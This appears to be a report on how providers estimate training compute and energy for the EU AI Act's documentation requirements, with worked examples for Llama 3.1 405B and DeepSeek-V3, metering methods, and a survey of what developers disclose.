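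The footnote probably contains a mistake. *Scaling laws for neural language models*, the 2020 paper the Commission cites for the formula, compares one twelfth of the input length with the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside the model). By that comparison, attention adds a share of compute roughly equal to the input length divided by twelve times the width. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so attention adds about 4% on texts of 8,000 tokens and about two thirds on texts of 131,000. A provider that trains mostly on long texts shouldn't rely on the short formula, even if the footnote allows it.

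### Checking one method against the other: Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test case because Meta published the inputs for both methods. Meta trained the model's 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the short formula. Erben and colleagues cite a more detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. The two figures are close because only about 5% of the training used very long texts.

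For the hardware-based approach, Meta's model card gives 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours, or about 78 days on the 16,384 chips Meta used. At full speed, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, but the actual total depends on utilisation.

| Assumed utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the short formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 × 10^25 | 45% higher |
| 40% | 4.4 × 10^25 | 16% higher |
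| 35% | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1% higher |

The Commission's 50% utilisation figure is too high for this run, for which Meta reported 38% to 43%. Meta's range gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, still somewhat more than either architecture-based figure. Chip failures explain little of the difference, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that such failures lowered utilisation in this run by only about 1%. The GPU-hours may include work that the token count leaves out, such as post-training. The model's status is the same whichever figure is used.

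### Total and active parameters: DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with only the active parameters, about a third of the systemic-risk threshold. Using all the parameters raises the result to 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold and more than the figure for Llama 3.1 405B.

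The annex defines P as the total number of parameters, which is correct for the dense models the formula is meant for. For a mixture-of-experts model, P has to be the number of active parameters. The annex has no worked example of such a model, so it is easy to use the total by mistake.

The figure of 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP cannot be right, because it would require DeepSeek's chips to run at three times their maximum speed. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with the same peak speed. Running at that speed in 8-bit arithmetic for all of those hours, the chips could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

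The correct figure implies a utilisation of 33% against the chips' 16-bit peak, or about 17% against their 8-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, so someone might combine the 8-bit peak with the Commission's 50% utilisation and get 9.9 × 10^24. That is three times too high and just below the threshold, but it looks plausible, unlike 6.0 × 10^25.

### Reinforcement learning

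The short formula assumes that the model takes each token through one forward pass and one backward pass. In reinforcement learning the model first has to write its attempts, and many of them may never reach the training step. A closer approximation is:

C ≈ (2 × P × G) + (6 × P × T)

Here P is the number of active parameters, G is the number of tokens the model generates and T is the number it then trains on. Suppose a model with 37 billion active parameters generates five trillion tokens and trains on one trillion of them. Generation takes 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP and training takes 2.2 × 10^23, for a total of 5.9 × 10^23. Applying the short formula to the one trillion tokens leaves out more than 60% of the compute. Applying it to all five trillion gives almost twice the correct total.

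The gap can be much wider. Erben and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, using about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Training on the resulting move took about 10^11 FLOP, so counting only the training would miss over 99% of the compute. AlphaGo Zero isn't a general-purpose model, but Erben and colleagues see similar methods emerging in language models. They would count all of the search, because the positions it produced depended on the model's ability at that moment and would have been much less useful for training another model.

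If post-training took about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute budget, as estimated, and the other 80% is the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP calculated above, the total is roughly 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. A model that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP before post-training and had the same split would exceed the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The hardware-based approach works better for reinforcement learning, since the chips are in use during both generation and training. But generation usually runs at lower utilisation, so applying the pre-training average throughout will overstate the total. Developers may also run several models on the same chips, and Erben and colleagues note that current tools can't measure utilisation separately for each model. They suggest using the peak speed for the smallest number format in use, which tends to overestimate compute.

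### The 30% margin

Providers may estimate training compute by any method as long as, in their best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The European Commission allows this because precise figures can be hard to obtain, particularly before training has finished. It expects providers to document their assumptions, method and remaining uncertainty.

Since the margin is 30% of the reported figure, a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP is stating that the true value lies between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25. That range includes the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, as does the range for any reported figure between roughly 7.7 × 10^24 (10^25 ÷ 1.3) and 1.4 × 10^25 (10^25 ÷ 0.7). An estimate in this band can meet the Commission's accuracy standard without showing whether the model is above or below the threshold.

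The example entries in the Form fall inside the band. Together, 400,000 A100-days and 200,000 H100-days come to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation and 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP at 35%.

The annex has no special rule for such cases. The legal presumption depends on the compute the developer actually used, so a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith could still turn out to have a systemic-risk model that it should have notified to the Commission. Providers can reduce the error, usually by first replacing an assumed utilisation with a measured one. An assumed 50% stays within the 30% margin only if the true value is between 35% and 65%. The usual range for language models starts at 20%, so a provider that hasn't measured its utilisation can't really claim to be within the margin. Even for Llama 3.1 405B, the short formula's answer would fall just outside the margin if the reported figure were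 5.5 × 10^25.

The margin is for uncertainty about amounts and shouldn't excuse leaving out compute that counts. If a provider knows that generating private synthetic data took a quarter of its compute, it should include that quarter. Erben and colleagues propose a more lenient approach, in which a provider could skip detailed tracking of operations that together use less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asked for it. They argue that amounts this small fall within the measurement error. That holds for a model at 4 × 10^25, but not for one at 9 × 10^24, where an untracked 15% could decide the model's status.

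### Using both methods

Erben and colleagues propose requiring every provider to report both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate. Across 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. If a provider used only the method that gave the lower result, its estimate could therefore easily differ from the other by more than 30%.

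They propose using the geometric mean, the square root of the two estimates' product. If the estimates are 1.0 and 1.4 × 10^25, the mean is 1.18 × 10^25, and a 30% margin around it includes both. For Llama 3.1 405B, the geometric mean of the short formula's 3.8 × 10^25 and the hardware figure at 40% utilisation is 4.1 × 10^25, very close to the detailed calculation.

Averaging the two estimates makes sense only when they roughly agree. For DeepSeek-V3, the geometric mean of the correct and incorrect figures is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is not a meaningful estimate of the model's training compute. A large gap is a reason to look for a mistake before averaging.

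Erben and colleagues would pick the hardware-based method if a regulator had to choose one, because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model's design. But it fits the Commission's counting rules less well, because total GPU-hours don't distinguish a fine-tuning run from an evaluation or a failed experiment, and the annex treats these differently. A provider relying on hardware records needs to label each job by purpose when it runs, since it may be impossible to work out the purpose from a cloud bill a year later.

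The study also recommends raising the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. Erben and colleagues argue that 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. However, their projections of how many would exceed it by August 2026 were extremely uncertain, ranging from 25 to 2,007 across all their dates. These are outside experts' views, but the European Commission accepts that it must adjust the threshold when technological developments require it. At 10^26, Llama 3.1 405B would be below the threshold at every utilisation in the table above, and a 30% error would leave it unclear whether a model exceeds the threshold if its compute is between about 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

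## Calculating the energy used for training

The annex to the Commission's guidelines covers only compute, so a provider must choose its own method for the energy field in the Form, at least until the EU's study of a common method produces one. An electricity meter at the data centre or server rack gives the most accurate figure. Software that reads the chips' built-in sensors misses part of the consumption, and a calculation from GPU-hours and rated power is usually even less accurate. A provider that knows only its FLOP count can also estimate megawatt-hours, but with more guesswork.

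### Metering

In a data centre, electricity usually passes through an uninterruptible power supply, which supplies power during short cuts, and then through power distribution units in the server racks. Operators can meter it at either point, or where it enters the building. A meter at the building entrance also records the electricity used for cooling, but operators can attribute its reading to one model only if the site did nothing else during the training run.

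*AI, Climate, and Regulation* (Ebert, Alder and colleagues, 2024) recommends adding up the measured energy use of the servers that trained the model and reporting the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE) separately. Readers can then multiply the two to get the site total, or use the server figure alone to compare models without the effect of the building's efficiency.

The provider needs to know which servers it used and when, and to have the meter readings for that period. A company that trains in its own data centres should have all of this. A company that rents servers depends on the operator for readings, and the operator may not have one for each server. Ebert and colleagues cite a July 2023 industry survey in which 66% of data centres could track power at least by rack, but only about a third could track it by server. They assume that cloud platforms can track customers' power use,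 but found that the platforms didn't report it to customers as part of the service.

EU law only partly fills this gap. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report that equipment's energy use each year, but only as a total for the site. Germany also requires operators to tell each customer how much energy that customer used in the year. A customer that trained three models would still have to divide its total among them.

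Power draw also varies during training. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Meta's account of training Llama 3, in which tens of thousands of chips could pause at once and change the site's draw by tens of megawatts. A meter that accumulates kilowatt-hours captures these swings, which a few spot readings in kilowatts can miss.

*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the power drawn by a server with eight H100s, measured at the rack. While training a language model with 13 billion parameters, the server drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts, and the eight-hour run used 62 kilowatt-hours. The manufacturer rates the server at 10.2 kilowatts, but it reached only 8.48 kilowatts in a stress test that pushed the chips, processors and memory to their limits.

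### Reading the chips' sensors

Nvidia's chips report their own power draw, and so do many ordinary processors. CodeCarbon, a widely used free tool, takes these readings at short intervals and adds them up. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) gives its formula:

E = (E_GPU + E_CPU + E_memory) × PUE

The first two terms come from sensors, and the tool estimates the third. A firm that rents whole servers and has administrator rights can run CodeCarbon without the operator's help, but only the operator knows the PUE. The firm has to install the tool before training starts because it can't take the readings afterwards.

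The sensors don't cover losses in the server's power supply, fans or network equipment. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, measured how much this matters by running 30 image classifiers and 20 language models on a workstation with a single Nvidia RTX 4090, plugged into a basic energy meter. CodeCarbon's estimates followed the general pattern of the meter readings but were consistently 20% to 30% too low.

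Fischer also tested estimates that multiply running time by a fixed power. These ranged from 40% too low for large models to 40% too high for small ones. He took the power of the graphics chip, an RTX 4090, from a popular online calculator, which lists it as 300 watts. Nvidia rates the chip at 450 watts, which explains part of the error, and the whole machine drew up to 534 watts.

Fischer tested inference on one desktop machine, so adding a third to a CodeCarbon reading may not give the right figure for a server with eight chips, its own fans and a fast network. The error also depends on how the software uses the machine. For nearly all the image classifiers, the error was more than ten times as large when Fischer ran them on the CPU instead of the GPU.

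Agreement between two software tools is only limited evidence that either is accurate. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compares CodeCarbon with EcoLogits, a tool that estimates energy from a model's size and the number of tokens it produces. Over 31 runs with four models, the median CodeCarbon reading was 0.9 times the EcoLogits estimate. If CodeCarbon was 20% to 30% too low on those servers as well, the true consumption was roughly 13% to 29% above the EcoLogits estimate. According to an overview of measurement tools by the G7 French Presidency (2026), EcoLogits covers only inference, so it cannot provide a figure for the training field.

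### Calculating from GPU-hours

Without a meter or sensor logs, the provider can use this formula:

E = G × P × S × PUE

G is the number of GPU-hours and P is the average power of one chip in watts, so E is in watt-hours. S, the server overhead, is the power of the whole server divided by the power of its AI chips. It accounts for the ordinary processors, memory, fans and power supply.

The provider can get G from its own job records or its cloud bill. The chips' sensors can measure P, and a provider without those measurements usually uses the rated power in the data sheet. S requires a measurement of the whole server, which the operator may have, or a published measurement for the same type of server. The operator also has the PUE. Ebert and colleagues give a world average of 1.58 for 2023, but the PUE of any one site can be very different. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported 1.1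 for its own data centres in the same year.

Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training*, tested how much rated power differs from the power servers actually draw. They combined the measurements from Latif and colleagues' server with a cloud company's published data on training runs that used up to 64 servers of eight H100s each. For each run, they compared the metered energy with three estimates.

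| Power assumed for the server | Average error |
|---|---|
| Rated power of its eight chips only | 27% |
| Rated power of the whole server | 37% |
| Power from a model fitted to the measurements | 11.5% |

A chart in the same paper also includes four validation runs and gives 22% for the chips' rating and 42% for the server's. The chips' rating is generally too low because it excludes the rest of the server, and the server's rating is too high because no run drew more than 76% of it on average. In the fitted model, power rises from the server's idle draw of 1.86 kilowatts and levels off as computation per server grows.

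The fitted model's error on the validation runs was only 5.4%, but those runs used at most nine servers. Newkirk and colleagues acknowledge that the largest commercial runs, which use tens of thousands of chips, may behave differently. A provider with a run of that size would do better to meter a sample of its own servers for a few days and use the average.

Newkirk and colleagues also estimate the electricity used by a hypothetical run on 20,000 H100s for 90 days. Their fitted model gives 49 gigawatt-hours (GWh), while using the server's rated power gives 68 GWh. Both totals include a PUE of 1.1 and another 10% for power conversion and switching. This seems to count some losses twice, because PUE already covers power losses between the site's meter and the servers. Without the extra 10%, the fitted model gives about 43 GWh.

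### An example: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's model card *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers all three sizes of Llama 3.1, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405-billion-parameter model, on H100s rated at 700 watts. Multiplying the GPU-hours by the rated power gives about 21.6 gigawatt-hours.

That total appears to cover the chips alone. Meta describes its power figure as adjusted for the data centre's efficiency, but 700 watts is exactly the chip's rating and the card gives no PUE. In *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*, a discussion on the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the user mrchrisadams noticed that Meta's link to its method leads to a paper that seems to be about Google. The discussion also quotes Meta's paper on the earlier Llama 2, whose calculation used rated power and left out the network, the rest of the server and cooling. Meta may well have done the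 same for Llama 3.1.

Latif and colleagues' figure of 7.92 kilowatts for eight chips is equivalent to 990 watts per chip, or 1.41 times the rated 700 watts. Using 1.41 for S brings the total to about 30,500 megawatt-hours, and applying PUE raises it further.

| What the figure covers | Megawatt-hours | Compared with chips alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at rated power | 21,600 | |
| Whole servers, at 990 watts per chip | 30,500 | 41% higher |
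| Whole site, PUE of 1.1 | 33,600 | 56% higher |
| Whole site, PUE of 1.3 | 39,700 | 84% higher |
| Whole site, PUE of 1.58 | 48,200 | 123% higher |

Every row describes the same training run. The last row is unlikely for a company of Meta's size, but a smaller developer in an average data centre could have that gap between its chip figure and its share of the site's electricity.

The figure of 990 watts per chip comes from a single server. In Newkirk and colleagues' data, a run on 64 servers used 465 kilowatt-hours in 0.95 hours, or about 960 watts per chip, including an estimate for the network that connects the servers. Using 960 watts would lower the Llama figures by only 3%, so the uncertainty about PUE matters far more here.

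If Meta had no meter readings, it could enter 3.4 × 10^4 MWh in the Form. The method note (recommended length 100 words) could read: "This is an estimate. We multiplied 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours by 990 W per chip, a server-level figure from published measurements, and by an assumed PUE of 1.1. The total excludes separate test runs and data preparation. The chips alone, at rated power, would have used 2.2 × 10^4 MWh." The last sentence lets a reader compare the entry with one from a provider that counted only chips.

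The note matters because there's little else to check the entry against. Hugging Face points out that verifying training energy often depends on trusting the developer's own data.

### Starting from compute alone

A provider that has a FLOP count but no GPU-hours can divide the count by the number of operations the chips perform per joule to get the energy in joules. A joule is one watt for one second, and a megawatt-hour is 3.6 × 10^9 joules.

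E = C ÷ (H × U ÷ P)

C, H and U are the training compute, peak speed and utilisation from the hardware-based approach, and P is again the power of one chip. An H100 running at its peak of 989 trillion operations per second on 700 watts would perform 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. At 40% utilisation, that falls to 5.7 × 10^11. For the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that the short formula gives for Llama 3.1 405B, the chips would therefore use about 18,700 megawatt-hours, 13% less than the figure from GPU-hours. Server overhead and PUE apply as before.

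The company Digital4Better uses the same reasoning in a different order. It calculates the FLOP from the model's size and the number of tokens, converts them into GPU-hours using a utilisation rate, and then converts the hours into energy.

The provider knows its own FLOP count, but to calculate energy it also needs the chip type and a realistic utilisation figure, both of which a cloud supplier may hold. Utilisation is the main source of uncertainty, since over its usual range the Llama estimate falls from 37,400 megawatt-hours at 20% to 12,500 at 60%. Outsiders estimating the training energy of closed models face the same problem with even less information.

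Recomputing activations can cause a subtler error. The Commission lets providers leave this work out of the compute figure, but the chips still use electricity to do it. If a provider counts six operations per parameter for each token but its software counts eight when it reports utilisation, the energy estimate will be 25% too low. The compute and utilisation figures have to treat recomputation the same way.

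### Idle machines and other runs

The energy calculation for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters that an international group of researchers trained in France in 2022, is still a good example of thorough accounting. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat multiplied 1.08 million A100 GPU-hours by the chip's 400-watt rating to get 433 megawatt-hours. On France's low-carbon grid, at 57 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, this produced 24.7 tonnes of emissions. They then added 14.6 tonnes for idle consumption, the electricity that equipment uses just by being switched on. At the same emissions rate, that is about 256 megawatt-hours.

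The electricity total therefore rises to roughly 690 megawatt-hours, 59% more than the first figure. Some of the increase may be double counting, since a chip's rated power already covers its idle draw. Making the hardware added 11.2 tonnes of emissions, for a total of 50.5 tonnes. Those manufacturing emissions belong in a carbon footprint but not in the Form's energy field.

The BLOOM researchers reported the project's smaller models and experiments separately from the final run. Many developers omit such work without saying so. The compute annex excludes failed experiments, but the Form doesn't specify whether the energy figure should too. The simplest solution is to enter the energy used by the jobs counted in the compute figure and give the energy for other runs in the method note.

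The main energy figure should include fine-tuning, because fine-tuning counts towards compute. It can be a noticeable share of the energy used to train a small model. Ebert and colleagues cite 51,686 kilowatt-hours for training BLOOMZ-7B, a smaller relative of BLOOM, and another 7,571 (15% more) for fine-tuning it.

When a chip fails, the developer usually restarts from the last saved copy of the model and repeats some of the training. GPU-hours and meter readings include the repeated training, but an estimate from parameter and token counts leaves it out unless the utilisation figure allows for the lost time.

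The way a developer runs the job also affects its energy use. Latif and colleagues trained an image classifier twice on the same data, once in batches of 512 images and once in batches of 4,096. The larger batches raised the server's median draw from 4.68 to 6.26 kilowatts but cut the training time from almost 27 hours to about five, so the energy used fell from 123 to 30 kilowatt-hours. An estimate based on the server's rated power of 10.2 kilowatts would have been more than twice the energy the longer run used.

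### Energy and carbon

Developers sometimes publish carbon dioxide emissions without an energy figure. Readers can calculate the energy only if they know the emissions rate the developer used, which depends on the electricity supply. Meta reports 8,930 tonnes for Llama 3.1 405B. If that covers only the 21,588 megawatt-hours for the chips, the rate was 414 kilograms per megawatt-hour. At BLOOM's rate, the same electricity would have produced about 1,230 tonnes.

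Even a single place can have more than one reasonable emissions rate. For a data centre in Iowa, Newkirk and colleagues find an average of 428 kilograms per megawatt-hour for the regional grid and 806 for its non-baseload power plants, which adjust their output to demand. Using the second rate instead of the first nearly doubles the calculated emissions for the same electricity use.

Meta's figure of 8,930 tonnes is location-based, meaning it is calculated from the emissions of the grid that supplied the electricity. The model card also gives a market-based figure of zero, which accounts for the renewable energy Meta buys to match its consumption. Market-based figures may be useful for judging a company's energy purchasing, but this one would be zero for a training run of any size, so it can't be used to estimate how much electricity the training used.

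Carbon totals can also combine several activities. Willison quotes Mistral AI's figure for its Large 2 model, 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which covers both training and 18 months of use. Even with the exact emissions rate, a reader couldn't calculate the training energy from that total. A provider that has calculated only emissions needs to find the electricity figure it used for that calculation to fill in the Form.

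### The inference field

The provider can calculate the operation count for its chosen inference task from the model's design or measure it while the model runs. Oliver and Bommasani also ask for a description of the hardware, such as "64 A100s".

Generating 100,000 tokens with Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8.1 × 10^16 FLOP, plus more for reading the prompt and for attention. The FLOP count is the same on old and new chips and at any hour of the day, but the electricity use varies. A language model generates one token at a time, and for each one the chips have to fetch the parameters from memory. If the provider processes many users' requests together, one fetch serves all of them. With few requests, the chips spend most of their time waiting for the parameters.

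At 40% utilisation, H100s at their rated power would use about 0.04 kilowatt-hours for the 100,000 tokens. At 1%, they would use 1.6 kilowatt-hours, forty times as much, but the entry in the Form would be the same. Chips may draw somewhat less than their rated power while waiting, but not enough to offset a difference that large. The number of parameters is also an unreliable guide to energy use. In Fischer's meter readings, some small language models used much less energy to answer questions than their size suggested.

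The total also depends on how much people use the model. Ebert and colleagues cite research on the BLOOM model family finding that 200 to 500 million uses, depending on the model's size, consume as much energy as the original training. A service with ten million requests a day would reach that point in 20 to 50 days.

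## What developers publish voluntarily

For most of the best-known models, developers have not published the inputs needed for the calculations in the last two sections. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, generally published parameter counts and compute until about 2022, then largely stopped for closed models, which customers can use only as an online service. Companies that release open weights, meaning anyone can download the model's parameters, still tend to publish more. Few developers ever published energy figures, although a common account is that they did so until about 2022 too.

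### Before and after GPT-4

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3, lists the parameters, training tokens and compute for every version of the model in an appendix. The largest version had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI used 300 billion tokens and 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP to train it. The paper gives an energy figure of about 0.4 kilowatt-hours for generating 100 pages of text, but no total for training. A year later, a team from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the training energy at 1,287 megawatt-hours.

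Google went further in its 2022 paper on PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. Besides the token count (780 billion) and the compute (about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP), the paper lists the type and number of chips, the hours they ran, their utilisation, the data centre's PUE and the training emissions (271 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent). A reader could calculate the compute by either of the Commission's methods and make a good estimate of the electricity used.

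The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in March 2023, does not disclose the model's training compute or energy use. One chart shows how loss fell as compute rose, but OpenAI scaled the axis so that GPT-4's compute equals 1, and readers can't tell how much that was. Two months later, Google withheld the size of PaLM 2. Anthropic had never published parameter counts for its Claude models.

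### The reasons for withholding, and the replies

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons for not disclosing the model's training compute. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

The competitive argument against disclosure is stronger for parameter and token counts than for compute or energy totals. Parameters and tokens together show how a developer divided its compute between a larger model and more data, and finding a good balance takes expensive experiments. A compute total alone shows roughly what the developer spent, but many combinations of size and data give the same total. Energy reveals even less, because it also depends on the type of chip and the efficiency of the data center. A company could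 publish its compute and energy rounded to one significant figure and reveal very little to its rivals.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI companies on what they disclose. IBM earned every available point for disclosing the resources that went into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. The researchers attribute the difference mostly to company choice, since nothing in the market forces disclosure or rules it out. That conclusion seems hasty for frontier companies, because IBM isn't competing to build the most capable model. Its example shows that disclosure is possible, but not how much it would hurt OpenAI's competitive position.

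The safety argument for withholding information is stronger for training methods than for compute totals. A group with the resources to use 10^25 FLOP would learn little about building a dangerous model from knowing that someone else had used that much. OpenAI itself later published the GPU-hours for gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download and modify. If the models were safe enough to release, it's hard to see how publishing their GPU-hours could have added any danger.

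Withholding figures also harms the companies. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use. Of these, 53 included the claim that a request uses 3 watt-hours, or ten times as much as a Google search. The researchers traced the claim to an interview remark by Alphabet's chairman, who has no connection with OpenAI, combined with a 2009 figure for the energy used by a search. They argue that exaggerated estimates damage developers' reputations and make them even less willing to publish.

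In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to share more technical details with third parties who could weigh competitive and safety concerns against the scientific value of openness. The AI Office can now demand some of those details in confidence, which addresses most of the concern about competition.

### How many developers disclose

The index is the most detailed count, and the December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using one flagship model from each. Nine indicators concern compute: the amount used in the final training run, the amount including research and experiments, the duration, the hardware, who provided it, energy use, carbon emissions, water use, and how the company divides its computing capacity between teams. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents.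 Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest the scores.

On average, the companies earned 26% of the compute points. IBM and Writer, which sells models to businesses, each earned all nine points, and without them the average falls to 12%. Only these two earned a point for disclosing the amount of compute or the energy used in the final training run. Nine companies named their compute provider, the only compute indicator that more than half of the companies met. Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI earned no compute points. The researchers add that the developers of the models with the highest estimated compute were the most opaque about it.

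A developer that earns no point for the amount of compute may still have disclosed it indirectly. DeepSeek earned four compute points but not that one, although it had published GPU-hours and the type of chip, which are enough to calculate the FLOP. Meta publishes the same inputs and didn't earn the point either.

With energy, by contrast, a company can earn the point without disclosing a figure if it states that it lacks the information and names the supplier that has it, much as a provider can enter "N/A" in the Model Documentation Form. The researchers adopted this rule partly after talking to companies that train on other firms' servers. They report that IBM and Writer did disclose their energy use, but in a future edition the energy score could rise without any more companies doing so.

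The index is also a poor measure of change over time. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, the average score fell by 17 points in a year, to 41. But the researchers had made several indicators stricter and kept only nine of the 100 unchanged. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report is a more direct sign of a decline. It fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

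Luccioni and colleagues' study is better suited to measuring the trend. It sorts 754 models released between 2010 and the first quarter of 2025 into three groups. Direct disclosure means the developer reported energy use or emissions, either measured or estimated. Indirect disclosure means the developer published compute data or released the weights, which lets outsiders estimate the impact of training or use. The remaining models have no disclosure.

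| Period | Result |
|---|---|
| 2010 to 2018 | No direct disclosure; 17% of models had indirect disclosure |
| 2019 to 2022 | Disclosure improved; direct disclosure peaked at 10% of models in 2022 |
| First quarter of 2025 | Most models had no disclosure |

Even in the peak year, only 10% of notable models came with energy or emissions figures, which doesn't support the idea that developers once published them routinely. The study's indirect group also includes models whose developers released the weights but disclosed nothing about training, because researchers can run these models and measure the electricity they use. The share of models for which someone could estimate training energy is therefore probably smaller than the study's totals suggest.

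Luccioni and colleagues also weighted disclosure by use, with data from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. In May 2025, 84% of the tokens went through models with no disclosure, 14% through models with indirect disclosure and 2% through models with direct disclosure. Of the 20 most-used models, only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had direct disclosure. The data doesn't include use of the ChatGPT or Gemini apps, so the share without disclosure was probably higher across all users.

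The list of 754 models comes from Epoch AI, which calls a model notable if, for example, it improved on the best result on a recognised benchmark or has more than 1,000 citations. Many of the training compute figures in the database are Epoch AI's own estimates, not developers' disclosures. Counting disclosures therefore requires checking how Epoch AI obtained each figure, which the database records separately.

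### What each developer gives

The next table covers nine leading developers, plus OpenAI's gpt-oss and Apertus, a fully open model from Switzerland. All the models except Anthropic's date from 2025. Most of these developers have since released newer models, so each row shows a developer's practice for the listed model, not necessarily for its latest one.

| Developer and model | Parameters | Training tokens | GPU-hours or FLOP | Energy | Emissions |
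|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 (largest) | 235 billion | 36 trillion | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | No | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.9 million GPU-hours | No | No |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Meta, Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 40 trillion | 5.0 million GPU-hours | No | 1,354 tonnes |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | No | No | No | No | No |
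| Moonshot, Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 15.5 trillion | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, o3 | No | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | "Trillions" | 2.1 million GPU-hours | No | No |
| xAI, Grok 3 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Swiss AI, Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP | 5,000 MWh | No |

Every row with a parameter count belongs to an open-weight model, so the developer had little to gain by hiding the number. Open-weight developers differ in whether they publish compute and energy figures. Alibaba and Moonshot give model size and the amount of training data, so a reader can calculate a compute figure with the short formula, using the active parameters. Only one developer in the table gives an energy figure.

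Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is a good example of what a frontier company's card now contains. It has more than 200 pages, mostly about tests of the model's abilities, risks and behaviour, with less than a page on training. The training section describes the kinds of data used and the company's web crawler, mentions a post-training stage and gives the model's knowledge cutoff date, but it has no figure for any of the five items in the table.

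Anthropic's other recent releases look similar. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card for the newer 5.2 models, Mowshowitz (2026) titles the section on training "The Usual Model Training Summary". In December 2026 Anthropic said that most of its 2026 models were below 10^26 FLOP, but this is an upper limit for a group of models, not a figure for any one of them.

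These cards have grown longer while the resource figures have disappeared from them. Their main subject is now whether a model is safe to release, and their writers may not consider electricity part of that question. OpenAI's two reasons explain why a company might remove a figure, but not why so few companies included energy when they were still publishing everything else.

### Open models and partial disclosure

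OpenAI and Google disclose more about their open models than about their flagships. OpenAI's card for gpt-oss, from August 2025, gives total and active parameters for both models and 2.1 million H100-hours of training for the larger one. In the same year, the index scored OpenAI on o3 and gave it no compute points. Google gives no training emissions for Gemini, but Luccioni and colleagues cite 1,248 tonnes for Gemma, its family of open models. Both companies can evidently produce the figures, and they publish them for the models that would teach competitors least, which fits Sutskever's account of the motive.

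Erben and colleagues' estimate for R1's post-training was 20%, but the GPU-hours DeepSeek has disclosed imply a much lower share. In September 2025, in the supplement to its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek reported using 147,000 H800 GPU-hours for R1 and the experimental model that preceded it. The base model had taken 2.788 million, so post-training accounted for about 5% of the total hours. Its share of the operations was probably smaller still, because utilisation is lower during generation.

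The most thorough energy accounts come from organisations outside the index, which covers only companies. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the data, code and weights for its OLMo models. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), Morrison and colleagues at the institute measured power during training and found that it varied between about 15% and 85% of the hardware's maximum. They also counted the development work before the final runs, such as failed attempts and small-scale tests, which had about half as much environmental impact as training itself.

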